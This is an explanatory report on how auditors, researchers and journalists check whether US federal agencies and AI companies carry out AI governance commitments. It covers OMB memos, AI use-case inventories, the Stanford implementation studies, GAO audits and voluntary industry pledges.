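# Measuring Whether AI Governance Commitments Are Implemented

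## What AI governance commitments are and what it means to carry one out

An AI governance commitment is a public undertaking about how an organization will build or use artificial intelligence. Some commitments are binding, including statutes, presidential executive orders, and the memos in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies. Others are voluntary, such as the pledges AI companies have signed at the White House and the safety frameworks that set out how a company will assess severe risks from its most capable models. Governments and companies have made many commitments of both kinds since 2019. Auditors, academics, campaign groups and journalists have repeatedly struggled to find out how many have been carried out, because most of the available evidence consists of statements the organizations wrote about themselves.

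Every year, US federal agencies must list their AI uses in an inventory and publish most of it. They must also answer questions about safeguards for deployed uses that are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes the question about monitoring multiple choice, with no field for a monitoring report, a date or a result. If an agency answers that monitoring is in place, the public can't tell from that answer alone whether it is.

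The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) filled in this form for Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to capture a face or fingerprints and receive possible matches from government records. In the January 2026 version of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the answer on monitoring was that monitoring protocols were still being developed. The same answer appeared under operator training, where the question was whether officers had learned to interpret the app's output, presumably because someone chose the wrong menu option. Readers cannot find the right answer because the form gives the public no supporting document to check. ICE was candid that the monitoring work was unfinished, but it could have chosen the affirmative answer without doing any more monitoring.

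### Output, practice and effect

An evaluator can check a commitment at three levels. The *output* is the document or office that the commitment requires. The *practice* is the required activity. The *effect* is the result that the activity was meant to produce.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires agencies to apply safeguards called "minimum practices" to high-impact AI, including testing a system before deploying it. The output of this requirement is a test report, or just an answer on the inventory form. The practice is running the system on suitable cases before officials begin to rely on it, and dealing with the failures. The effect is that the system makes fewer harmful mistakes in service than it would have made untested. An outsider can sometimes download evidence of the output. Evidence of the practice comes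 from test records or interviews with the people who ran the tests. The effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with how the same system would have performed if it had gone into service without the test. Error rates from the field would help but would not be enough on their own.

An agency can easily meet a commitment at one level but not another. Suppose it tests a face-matching app on well-lit, passport-style photographs and writes a report, but officers then use the app on moving people at night. The test took place and was documented, but it had no effect on the app's errors in those conditions. Now suppose careful engineers at a second agency test their app thoroughly on street photographs but write nothing down. The second agency has a better system than the first, even though its records are worse.

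Even a plain requirement like "pre-deployment" testing takes some work to check. Mobile Fortify went into operation on 20 May 2025, and eight months later its entry still listed pre-deployment testing as in progress. That was not yet a breach, since agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices. But a test that finishes after deployment is not a pre-deployment test, and a form that records only "yes" would not show the difference. The entry also states that ICE did not test or evaluate the underlying models, which belong to a sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, and refers readers to that agency's entry. A checker would therefore first have to work out which agency's test to look for.

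*Nominal compliance* means that the required output exists, but the practice behind it does not take place or nobody can show that it does. The monitoring question easily allows this. OMB tells agencies in the memo to conduct testing and periodic human review of systems in use, but on the form it asks only whether there is a process for doing so. An agency with a written process and no reviews could truthfully answer yes. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, warned against this sort of "box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy".

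The last part of the definition is a little harsh because it puts a diligent agency with poor records in the same class as an agency that did nothing. But outsiders can't distinguish the two, and a public commitment is worth little if nobody can ever tell whether it was kept. The term also doesn't imply bad faith, since the official who picks "yes" from a menu may well believe it. Organization theorists call the wider separation of formal policy from actual conduct "decoupling".

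Checking outputs is still worthwhile, because a missing output is much more informative than a present one. If a law orders 100 agencies to publish a plan and follow it, and 80 publish one, then anywhere from 0 to 80 have fully complied. The number of published documents is therefore an upper limit on how many agencies have fully complied, provided the checker has not overlooked a document on an obscure web page or counted a lawfully withheld one as missing.

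Whether an agency carried out a commitment is a separate question from whether the commitment was a good idea. An agency can faithfully carry out a harmful policy, or neglect a pointless one without harming anyone. In M-25-21, OMB replaced a memo from the previous administration and directed agencies to cut back "bureaucratic restrictions" on AI. People who disagree about that change can still agree on whether a department posted its plan by the deadline. The two questions are harder to separate for practices. OMB asks for monitoring "where feasible" and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", so a checker must judge what was feasible or appropriate before calling a missing safeguard a breach, and people who disagree about the policy will often disagree about that too.

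### The main commitments

Most of the cases that checkers have worked on, or soon will, come from twelve instruments. In the table, "who checks" means whoever the instrument assigns to check. Congress's auditors and the departments' own auditors can examine any of the federal instruments listed, even if the text doesn't mention them.

| Instrument | Date | Who is bound | What is promised | Who checks | Penalty |
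|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | Feb 2019 | Federal agencies | Support for AI research; plans from regulators on AI in their fields | OMB receives the plans | None |
| Executive Order 13960 | Dec 2020 | Federal agencies, except independent regulators | Principles for trustworthy AI; yearly inventory of AI uses | Agencies themselves | None |
| AI in Government Act | Dec 2020 | OMB and federal agencies | OMB guidance; agency compliance plans every two years | OMB | None |
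| New York City Local Law 144 | Dec 2021; enforcement from July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring tools | Yearly independent bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | City consumer and worker protection department | Up to $1,500 per violation |
| Advancing American AI Act | Dec 2022 | Federal agencies | The inventory, now as a duty in statute | OMB | None |
| White House voluntary commitments | From July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Security testing before release, sharing of risk information, labels for AI content | Nobody named | None |
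| Executive Order 14110 | Oct 2023 to Jan 2025 | Federal agencies; some AI developers | A broad program of rules, reports and appointments, many with deadlines | White House | None for agencies |
| OMB memo M-24-10 | Mar 2024 to Apr 2025 | Federal agencies | Chief AI officers, compliance plans, safeguards for AI affecting rights or safety | OMB | Agency must stop using the system |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at signing | A published safety framework; no release if severe risks stay above set thresholds | Nobody with enforcement powers | None |
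| OMB memo M-25-21 | Apr 2025 | Federal agencies | Chief AI officers, compliance plans, minimum practices for high-impact AI | OMB | Agency must stop using the system |
| California SB 53 | Sept 2025; in force Jan 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents | State attorney general; emergency services office receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
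| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Sept 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, board oversight | Auditors the companies hire; their own boards | None |

The federal rows build on one another. The inventory began as an instruction in Executive Order 13960, and Congress later wrote it into statute. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue guidance, which OMB did in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (M-24-10, 2024), later replaced by M-25-21. Executive Order 14110 did not remain in force after the change of administration, but the duty to file compliance plans did, and it runs until 2036.

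Only the city law and the California law carry fines. The sanction under the OMB memos is that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer has waived them. The agency initially decides whether its own system falls short. OMB says in a footnote that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person whom a face-matching app misidentifies has no claim under the memo itself.

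Seven companies signed the voluntary White House commitments in July 2023. The White House (2023) announced eight more that September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and one more signed in July 2024. A compliance rate for "the signatories" may therefore have a denominator of seven, fifteen or sixteen.

Output and practice are easiest to confuse in the table's newest entry, the "Super Intelligence" accord. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed as xAI in some accounts). In December 2026 they agreed to deadlines. By the end of that month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By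 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to convene a board committee. Nearly all of these are outputs. As Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. In January anyone will be able to count how many of the six companies have announced hiring an auditor, but that count won't show whether any auditor has examined a model.

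### Who checks, and what they can see

OMB has the most direct view of how agencies carry out the federal commitments. It receives their full inventories, including entries withheld from the public, and agencies must report each waiver to it within 30 days, with the evidence. But OMB relies on what agencies send, and it wrote the policy, which has the declared aim of speeding up AI adoption. Agencies must also have each high-impact system's impact assessment independently reviewed, which here means reviewed by someone in the same agency who did not help develop the system.

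The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has a statutory right to their records. In a review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO compared the inventories with the federal requirements and interviewed officials. In another review, at DHS, it examined whether the data used to develop a cybersecurity system listed in the inventory was reliable, which readers could not check from the public inventory. Inspectors general, the auditors placed inside departments, have similar access to their own department's records and can subpoena documents from outside it. Both GAO and inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them, and neither has a general right of access to AI companies. Under the accord, the companies choose the auditors who examine them, and those auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

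Journalists mostly work from public documents, but people also talk to them. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) recounts that the news site 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify before the app appeared in the DHS inventory. More often, journalists compare documents. When DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, FedScoop compared it with the January version and asked policy analysts about the differences. Such a comparison can show that an answer changed or disappeared but not why, and DHS did not respond before publication. Campaign groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology read the same files, focusing on the people the systems affect. These groups argue for a position, but anyone can check their reading against the published text.

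Academics have the least access to agencies but can cover the most of them. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its partners, searched for evidence across more than 200 federal agencies, far more than an audit team could visit. Its tracking of Executive Order 14110 relied on publicly available information, so the researchers could not confirm that an agency had done what the order required if the agency published nothing about it.

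## Tracking legal requirements line by line

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reports the first systematic attempt to determine, from public evidence alone, whether federal agencies had done what the early AI laws required. The three Stanford researchers checked how much of Executive Order 13859, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act the government had carried out by November 2022, and first released their results in a white paper that December. Broad aims such as public trust in AI are too vague to mark as done or not done, so the researchers broke each text into individual instructions and checked those one at a time.

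### From three texts to 45 requirements

They first extracted every line that directed a federal body to act. These lines usually contain the word "shall", as in "shall publish" or "shall consider". For each line, they recorded the wording, the body responsible, the expected result, and any deadline. They excluded one requirement whose deadline had not yet passed, which left 45.

They then sorted the requirements into three types. A *time-boxed* requirement has a date. Executive Order 13859, for instance, gave OMB 180 days to issue guidance on regulating AI. An *open-ended* requirement calls for a specific product but sets no date. For example, Congress told the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and technology for other agencies, to create an AI center of excellence. An *ongoing* requirement usually has neither a date nor a product. Agencies that fund research must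 "consider" AI a research priority, for example, and no document marks when they have done so.

The researchers searched public sources in October and November 2022 and recorded the status of each requirement as of 23 November. For documents that many agencies had to post, they tried the web address prescribed in the official instructions, ran a Google search with fixed wording, searched the agency's own site, and checked AI.gov, the government's AI website. They wanted to search as an ordinary member of the public would, reasoning that a disclosure has little value if nobody can find it. Following the same steps for every agency also treats them all alike and lets others repeat the search.

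Finally, the researchers coded each requirement as implemented, not implemented, or unknown. A time-boxed requirement counted as implemented if the result existed, even if it arrived late, and as not implemented if they found no public confirmation. A requirement without a date counted as implemented or not implemented only if public information strongly supported that conclusion. They coded the rest as unknown. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they assumed that officials had acted in good faith and decided in the agencies' favor.

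The written rules don't clearly separate "not implemented" from "unknown." A time-boxed requirement that left no public trace could count as not implemented, because nothing confirmed it, or as unknown, because nobody had to report on it publicly. Twelve of the 26 time-boxed requirements ended up as unknown, and a second team using the same rules might well classify a few of them differently.

### A rate between 27% and 84%

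| Type of requirement | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-boxed | 7 | 7 | 12 | 26 |
| Open-ended | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ongoing | 4 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) | 45 |

These totals come from adding up the section-by-section results in the paper's appendix, because the main text contains two errors. It lists 11 implemented requirements, which would be 24%, but gives the percentage as 27%. The summary table also swaps two column headings, so it appears to show that agencies implemented 16% of the requirements and failed on 27%. According to the appendix, agencies implemented 12 requirements: nine of the 23 in Executive Order 13859, two of the 16 in Executive Order 13960, and one of the six in the AI in Government Act.

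Lawrence and colleagues could confirm that agencies had carried out 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27%. The true share could be much higher, because the status of another 26 is unknown. If agencies carried out all 26, the share would be 38 of 45, or 84%. The public evidence is compatible with any share from 27% to 84%, assuming that the researchers coded the other 19 requirements correctly.

Dropping the unknowns and reporting 12 out of 19, or 63%, would be reasonable only if agencies had carried out the unverifiable requirements about as often as the verifiable ones, and there is no good reason to assume so. Agencies like to announce what they have finished, so they may have carried out the unverifiable requirements less often. But many of these are duties to consider or explore something, which an official could satisfy quickly and would never announce.

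All seven confirmed failures involved requirements with deadlines. Among the 19 requirements without one, the researchers confirmed five successes and no failures. Agencies probably neglect some of these requirements too, but outsiders can rarely prove it because an agency without a deadline may still act later. It is less clear whether deadlines make agencies more likely to act. In the two executive orders, the researchers could confirm that 7 of the 22 requirements with deadlines had been implemented, compared with 4 of the 17 without, a small difference in favor of deadlines. But federal bodies met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

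At least three of the 12 requirements counted as implemented were met late. OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late. A White House committee was about as late with a report on cloud computing for AI research, and OMB was two months late in asking the public how to improve access to federal data. Counting only work finished on time would reduce the 12 successes to nine at most, or 20%.

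Counting lines also gives every line equal weight, as the researchers acknowledge. A duty to "consider" something counts as much as a duty to create a civil service job category for AI specialists, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had failed to do. Some lines also depend on others. The AI in Government Act told OMB to issue a memo on buying and using AI by October 2021, and told agencies to publish plans for following that memo by April 2022. OMB did not issue the memo, so the agencies had nothing to plan for, and OMB's one omission counted as two of the seven failures. The researchers published their line-by-line results so that readers could apply their own weights.

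### Who was supposed to publish

Two of the seven failures were requirements that applied to many agencies. Each appears as a single "no" in the count of 45, although some agencies had complied. The researchers therefore re-examined both requirements agency by agency, but had trouble determining which agencies they covered.

The first was the duty in Executive Order 13859 to publish a plan for regulating AI. It applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers, which the leaders of a White House committee were to identify. No list was public, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a member of the committee, so they drew up their own list of 41 agencies, made up of cabinet-level bodies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development.

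Five of the 41 agencies (12%) had posted a plan by November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline. The Department of Transportation, which oversees both aviation and car safety, was among the 36 that had not. The true rate may have been higher if the White House's unpublished list had fewer than 41 agencies, but a sensible list would probably still include Transportation.

The five plans differed greatly. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. Lawrence and colleagues took Energy's answers as a sign that some agencies had not seriously looked for their powers. Yet the Agency for International Development also reported no powers, information collections, barriers or planned actions, and they credited it with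 a commitment to transparency. An aid agency may well have nothing to regulate, and that might be partly true of Energy too. Readers can't tell from "None" alone whether officials searched carefully or didn't search at all.

The second requirement was the yearly inventory of AI uses under Executive Order 13960. To find out which agencies had to complete one, the researchers started with 278 agencies in a government sourcebook, removed the exempt ones, such as military and intelligence bodies and independent regulators, and adjusted for agencies that had closed or changed their names. That left 220. They then calculated what share of agencies in several groups had no inventory.

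| Agencies counted | Total | No inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, sub-agencies counted separately | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| All, parent agencies only | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| Over 400 employees, sub-agencies counted separately | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Over 400 employees, parent agencies only | 37 | 21 | 57% |
| Known AI uses, sub-agencies counted separately | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Known AI uses, parent agencies only | 23 | 11 | 48% |
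| Covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The paper's headline range is 47% to 78%. The last row comes from an appendix and covers the major departments and agencies that Congress placed under stricter financial management in 1990. People could truthfully report that either 78% or 23% of agencies had no inventory, depending on whether they wanted to embarrass the government or defend it.

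The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of group. The Department of Justice published one inventory that listed uses at the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FBI but at none of the other 12 sub-agencies on the researchers' list. Justice complied if it is counted as a single parent agency, but 12 of its 15 parts did not if each is counted separately. Neither the order nor the official guidance made clear how parent agencies and sub-agencies should divide the work, so both ways of counting are defensible.

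The instructions also did not make clear whether an agency with no AI had to file an empty inventory, so many of the 168 agencies without one may have had nothing to list. To identify agencies that did use AI, the three researchers turned to a 2020 report that one of them, Daniel Ho, had co-written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. A 2019 search of 142 agencies for that report had found uses of machine learning at 64. Executive Order 13960 covered 49 of those 64, and 23 of the 49 had published nothing about their AI in an inventory, even though they probably had some to list.

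The researchers also used the 2020 list to check what agencies had published. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had announced that it did "not currently have any relevant AI use cases". But the 2020 report had found AI use cases there, and the researchers cited a 2021 news story about the department introducing an AI platform to fight grant fraud. They therefore counted the department as compliant in the rows for all agencies and for large agencies, because it had posted something, but as noncompliant in the rows for known AI users.

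This evidence is strong but doesn't quite prove that the announcement was false. The 2020 list included tools that agencies were only considering, some of the 2019 projects may have ended, and the order exempted research projects and AI built into common commercial products. The researchers rechecked all 23 parent agencies in the known-use group and remained unsure about two, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission, neither of which had published an inventory. Excluding them lowers the share of the group without an inventory only slightly, from 48% to 43%.

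The same kind of comparison exposed gaps in published inventories, which a count of those inventories would miss. Customs and Border Protection runs a face recognition service for travelers that has its own public website and six published privacy assessments but was missing from the DHS inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, but none from a fourth that had said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects.

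After the white paper appeared, several agencies, including the departments of Education and the Treasury, posted an inventory or an explanation. Lawrence and colleagues welcomed this but warned that a published measure can become a target, and agencies may then improve their scores without improving anything else. They blamed the original gaps mainly on vague instructions and a lack of staff and expertise.

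### Counting again in 2024

The next large set of requirements was easier to check. Executive Order 14110 and OMB's memo M-24-10 required each agency to name a chief AI officer by 27 May 2024. By 24 September, each agency also had to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it did not use AI covered by the memo and did not expect to. Requiring this statement removed much of the ambiguity that had affected the inventory count.

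In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun, Ho and colleagues (2025) searched for evidence of implementation at 266 agencies, with a cutoff of 20 October 2024. They found a named chief AI officer at 80 agencies, or 30%. All 24 agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act had publicly named one, as had nine of 11 other large independent agencies. When they counted by parent agency, the rate was 76%.

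The 30% figure measures public disclosure, since agencies had to notify OMB of the appointment but could do so without putting a name on a website. Wang and colleagues think the real rate was probably much higher. Even the White House's public list covered only 69 agencies. The share of the 266 agencies that made an appointment could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

Naming an officer is also easy. Of the 80 officers, 71 already held another senior post, such as chief information officer, and only one, at the Department of Justice, came from outside government. M-24-10 allowed double appointments, and some officials in small agencies told the researchers in interviews that the work would not fill a full-time job. But an agency could meet the requirement just by giving an official a second title, and it would be counted the same as an agency with a working office.

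The results for compliance plans were more informative because the plans had to be public. Forty-two agencies had published a plan, and 13 had published a statement that they had no covered AI. All 24 agencies in the Chief Financial Officers Act had filed, five of them late. Six of the 11 other large agencies had also filed, three of them late. In total, 30 of these 35 agencies (86%) had filed, and 22 of the 35 (63%) had filed on time.

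Wang and colleagues compared the 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published AI plans in 2022 and concluded that implementation had improved a great deal. The 41 agencies in the earlier group included small regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission, so a fairer comparison uses only agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. Five of the 19 such agencies in the earlier group (26%) had published a plan, compared with all 24 in 2024. The earlier agencies also had 18 months after their deadline to catch up, while the later ones had less than four weeks. Some of the change may reflect an easier task, because the earlier plans covered the regulation of AI and the later ones covered an agency's own use of it, but the improvement is still large.

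The researchers then looked at what the 42 plans contained. OMB had given agencies a template, which the researchers reconstructed from phrases that recurred across the plans. They divided its 18 items into 58 narrow questions, or indicators, and scored each answer as yes, partial or no. Plans usually scored lower on questions about how something worked than on questions about whether it existed. Thirty-seven of the plans (88%) mentioned an internal AI governance body, but only 14 (33%) explained how it would achieve its aims. Twenty-five (60%) reported guidance on generative AI, 14 (33%) reported specific safeguards for it, and nine (21%) described how the agency put those safeguards in place.

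A low score here is weak evidence of neglect, because M-24-10 did not require agencies to address every item. An agency with good safeguards would score badly if its drafter wrote tersely. A high score is also limited evidence, because some questions asked only what an agency intended to do.

Budgets offered a check that is harder to satisfy with words alone. Wang and colleagues looked for AI activities in the documents agencies used to justify their fiscal year 2025 spending requests to Congress. They found them at 94 of the 266 agencies (35%), 60 of which had given AI its own line. Only 18 agencies explicitly asked for money for the chief AI officer. The Department of Defense requested $435 million for its digital and AI chief, while the average request elsewhere was $270,000, enough for perhaps one or two people. The 35% somewhat understates how many agencies wrote about AI activities,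 because it counts 26 agencies whose budget documents the researchers did not find. Among the other 240, the share was 39%. As the researchers point out, an agency can also pay for AI oversight from its general technology budget, and it would then look as if it had set nothing aside.

### Why auditors report higher rates

Executive Order 14110 contained more than 100 requirements. The White House maintained that it had missed no deadline, but Wang and colleagues report that outsiders working from public information, including Stanford's tracking project, had trouble confirming this. GAO, which can demand agency records, selected 13 of the requirements, all due by the end of March 2024, and found all 13 fully implemented (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

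Most of the difference between 27% and 100% could come from how the two teams chose what to check. The two figures alone therefore don't show that the problem went away in 18 months.

The 13 requirements the auditors checked all had deadlines. According to FedScoop, they applied to only six agencies, and OPM was responsible for four of the requirements. Government Executive (2024) described them as tasks such as issuing guidance on managing AI, building up the AI workforce and coordinating policy. A central office will probably complete a specific task when it has a deadline and the White House is watching, but that reveals little about whether 200 other agencies carried out a standing duty. Based on this audit alone, the true rate for the whole order could be anywhere from just under 13% to 100%. The audit also measured completion more than punctuality. FedScoop reported that agencies had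 met the March deadline, but GAO gave the status of the requirements as of June.

Even if both teams had checked the same requirements, their access to different evidence would lead them to report different rates. Suppose an order tells ten agencies to send the White House a staffing estimate, and all ten do so by email. An auditor who reads the emails will report 100% implementation. An academic will find no public record and, under the Stanford rules, will code the requirement as unknown or even as not implemented. Both describe their evidence correctly, so the difference between their rates measures how much agencies do out of public view. It will be largest for duties that don't require publication.

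Even with inside access, GAO's auditors found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that agencies had not met all of their AI requirements and that there was still no government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI. Lawrence and her co-authors had reached the same conclusion about the guidance a year earlier from public sources. Wang and colleagues note that both reviews also found that OPM had not created the AI job category. The public method seems fairly reliable for showing that an agency has missed a deadline for a document that everyone would have noticed. Its weakness is that researchers using it can find no information about many of the other requirements.

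Inside access is also incomplete. While preparing *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of current federal AI requirements, GAO's auditors asked to meet officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but both offices declined. The science office sent written comments, and OMB did not respond to the draft.

### When the requirements change

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the same month Wang and her co-authors published their study. Requirements that agencies had already met still count as met. Those with later deadlines can't be counted as missed, because agencies no longer have to meet them. Most requirements whose status was unknown will probably stay that way, since agencies have little reason to publish proof that they complied with a rescinded order. Counting the unfinished requirements as failures in a final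 implementation rate would be unfair to the agencies, but excluding them would make the order look better implemented than it was.

Some of the duties reappeared in other texts. In M-25-21, issued about six months after agencies' first compliance plans had been due, OMB told agencies to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer and to publish new compliance plans by 30 September. A tracker organized by legal text would close the old entries and open new ones, and might not show that an agency had been doing the same thing all along. A tracker organized by duty would show the continuity, but someone would have to decide whether the new duty was the same as the old one, since the new compliance plans cover a different policy.

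GAO's September 2025 catalogue shows what a tracker would have to cover now. It lists 94 requirements as of July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos. Fifty-one fall on federal agencies in general and 15 on OMB. The catalogue does not include Executive Order 14110. The auditors described the requirements but did not rate whether anyone had met them, so the catalogue can't show what share has been met.

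Even as a denominator, the catalogue should be used with care because it lists some duties more than once. The duty to prepare an AI inventory appears under an executive order and again under M-25-21, and a third entry requires OMB to impose it. Compliance plans appear twice, once under a statute and once under the memo, so an agency could pass or fail two lines depending on whether it posts a single plan.

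Fifty of the 94 requirements have no due date. The auditors included only requirements with ongoing or forthcoming work, so the list omits one-off tasks that agencies had finished and has a larger share of standing duties than the original texts. Still, the undated requirements are the hardest for outsiders to check. They include most of the safeguards for high-impact AI, such as testing before deployment, human oversight and a chance to appeal, although agencies had until April 2026 to document these. One requirement is that agencies "be cognizant" of the risks when vendors use AI without having been asked to, and it is hard to think of any public record that would show whether an agency had met it.

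Another entry requires a White House committee to give technical advice to the National Council for the American Worker. That council no longer exists, but GAO kept the requirement on the list because it comes from Executive Order 13859, which is still in effect. It was one of the 26 requirements the Stanford researchers coded as unknown in 2022.

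## Whether agencies' AI inventories are complete and accurate

In 2022, the Stanford researchers counted missing inventories by checking only whether each agency had posted one. But a posted inventory can have half its fields blank, contain false answers, or omit the system that people most want to know about. These faults need separate checks because an inventory can have one without the others.

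| Question | How a checker can answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency publish an inventory? | Search its website | Whether the contents are any good |
| Did it fill in every required field? | Compare each entry with the official instructions | Whether the answers are true |
| Are the entries true? | Examine the system and its records, or question the people who run it | Whether the agency left other systems out |
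| Which uses are missing? | Compare the inventory with a list from another source | How many uses are missing from both lists |

Anyone with the official instructions can check whether an agency has published an inventory and whether any fields are blank. Checking whether an entry is true usually requires access to the agency. AI uses that the agency left out are the hardest to find, because the inventory contains no trace of them.

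### What GAO found in 20 inventories

In its December 2023 audit, GAO mainly checked the data fields in agencies' AI inventories. It examined 23 of the 24 agencies in the Chief Financial Officers Act, leaving out the Department of Defense because it had recently reported on that department. According to GAO, its auditors compared the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB, including entries withheld from the public, with the instructions from the council of federal chief information officers. They also ran electronic tests for obvious errors and questioned officials.

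Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned AI uses, more than half of them at NASA and the Department of Commerce. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported none. Agencies had cleared 888 of the uses for publication. GAO classed the other 353 as undisclosed, including any for which an agency had skipped the question, so the figure doesn't show how many uses officials thought too sensitive to publish.

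Only about 200 of the 1,241 uses were clearly in operation, and almost half were still plans. Agencies left the stage of development blank for 346 uses and gave an answer that was not among the options for another 151. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, wrote "FDA approved". With no valid answer for these 497 uses, or 40% of the total, the number in operation could have been anywhere from about 200 to about 700, though some of the invalid answers, such as "exploratory", suggest it was closer to 200.

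Five agencies supplied all the required information for every use: OPM, the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation, and the departments of Justice and Education. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required information. Nine agencies listed 277 research projects that the instructions excluded, 22% of all the uses reported. Four listed some uses twice. DHS and the State Department listed uses that they later decided were not AI, and State withdrew 15 entries for that reason.

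The inventories' total of 1,241 includes research projects, duplicates and ordinary software that should not have been counted, and it omits AI uses that agencies overlooked. Nobody knows how many uses the agencies missed, so the correct total could be higher or lower.

The agencies gave mundane explanations. Veterans Affairs said that none of the form's options fitted its systems and that there was no "other" option. State said it had included research projects because it expected them to go into use eventually, and the US Agency for International Development cited a staff oversight. These explanations are believable, although officials have good reason to give auditors innocent ones. An agency trying to hide its AI would be unlikely to add research projects to its inventory.

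GAO called five inventories "comprehensive" after checking for missing answers and for entries that did not belong. Its published method does not include a search for uses that agencies had failed to enter. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no AI and received no recommendations from GAO, although the Stanford researchers had already pointed to evidence of AI there. GAO also found no fault with the Department of Justice's inventory, although the Stanford team had found no entries from 12 of the department's sub-agencies. Justice later reported 241 entries for 2024, an increase of 1,507% on 2023, which implies that the 2023 inventory had 15. Some of the 226 additional entries must be new tools, and OMB had issued fuller reporting instructions in the meantime, but a department that includes the FBI probably had more than 15 uses of AI in 2023.

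GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By August 2024, according to GAO's status page, it had closed four and left 31 open, including all 15 recommendations to correct inventories. DHS and Veterans Affairs submitted newer inventories, but GAO found that these still had gaps. Transportation had filled in the previous year's form. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its inventory but did not supply a copy. Several other agencies were waiting for new instructions from OMB, so they would be correcting a different form from the one GAO had audited.

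A closed recommendation also doesn't guarantee that the action behind it will last. GAO had recommended that OMB publish a roadmap of its planned AI policies. It closed the recommendation in July 2024 because Executive Order 14110 contained a suitable list of actions and deadlines. President Trump rescinded the order six months later.

### The inventory at Homeland Security

More reviewers have examined the DHS inventory than any other, using different methods. In February 2024 GAO checked whether the inventory's two cybersecurity entries were accurate, and DHS officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory but, according to GAO, acknowledged that it never confirmed whether they were AI. Two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, but it is more worrying that DHS had no step in its process that would have caught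 the mistake.

The other entry was real AI, a tool that detects personal information in reports of cyber threats so that analysts don't share it unnecessarily. GAO compared DHS's management of the tool with 11 recommended practices. The department followed four fully, five to varying degrees and two not at all. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. An inventory entry can therefore correctly identify a system as AI without showing how well the agency manages it.

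GAO recommended that DHS add a step to verify its inventory entries, and closed the recommendation after the department wrote new guidance in October 2024. The guidance makes an inventory manager in each part of DHS responsible for accuracy and has a department-wide lead review the submissions. In its note on the closure, GAO describes these roles but mentions no new test of entries. This confirms that DHS had a procedure for checking entries, but leaves open whether officials follow it and whether it catches errors.

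In an audit published in early 2025, the DHS inspector general used the department's internal inventory, which outsiders lacked, to look for AI uses missing from public reporting. The audit found 66, and DHS had no formal justification for leaving them out, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). One was ICE's facial recognition system, as Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) notes. The department's whole public inventory for 2023 had 67 entries, though the 66 missing uses may not all belong to that year.

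Some of the 66 uses may have qualified for an exemption, since agencies can withhold sensitive uses. But DHS had no recorded reasons for leaving them out, so its files would not show whether a use was lawfully excluded or overlooked. DHS could therefore have wrongly withheld at most 66 of the uses on its internal list, and this figure doesn't include any uses missing from that list.

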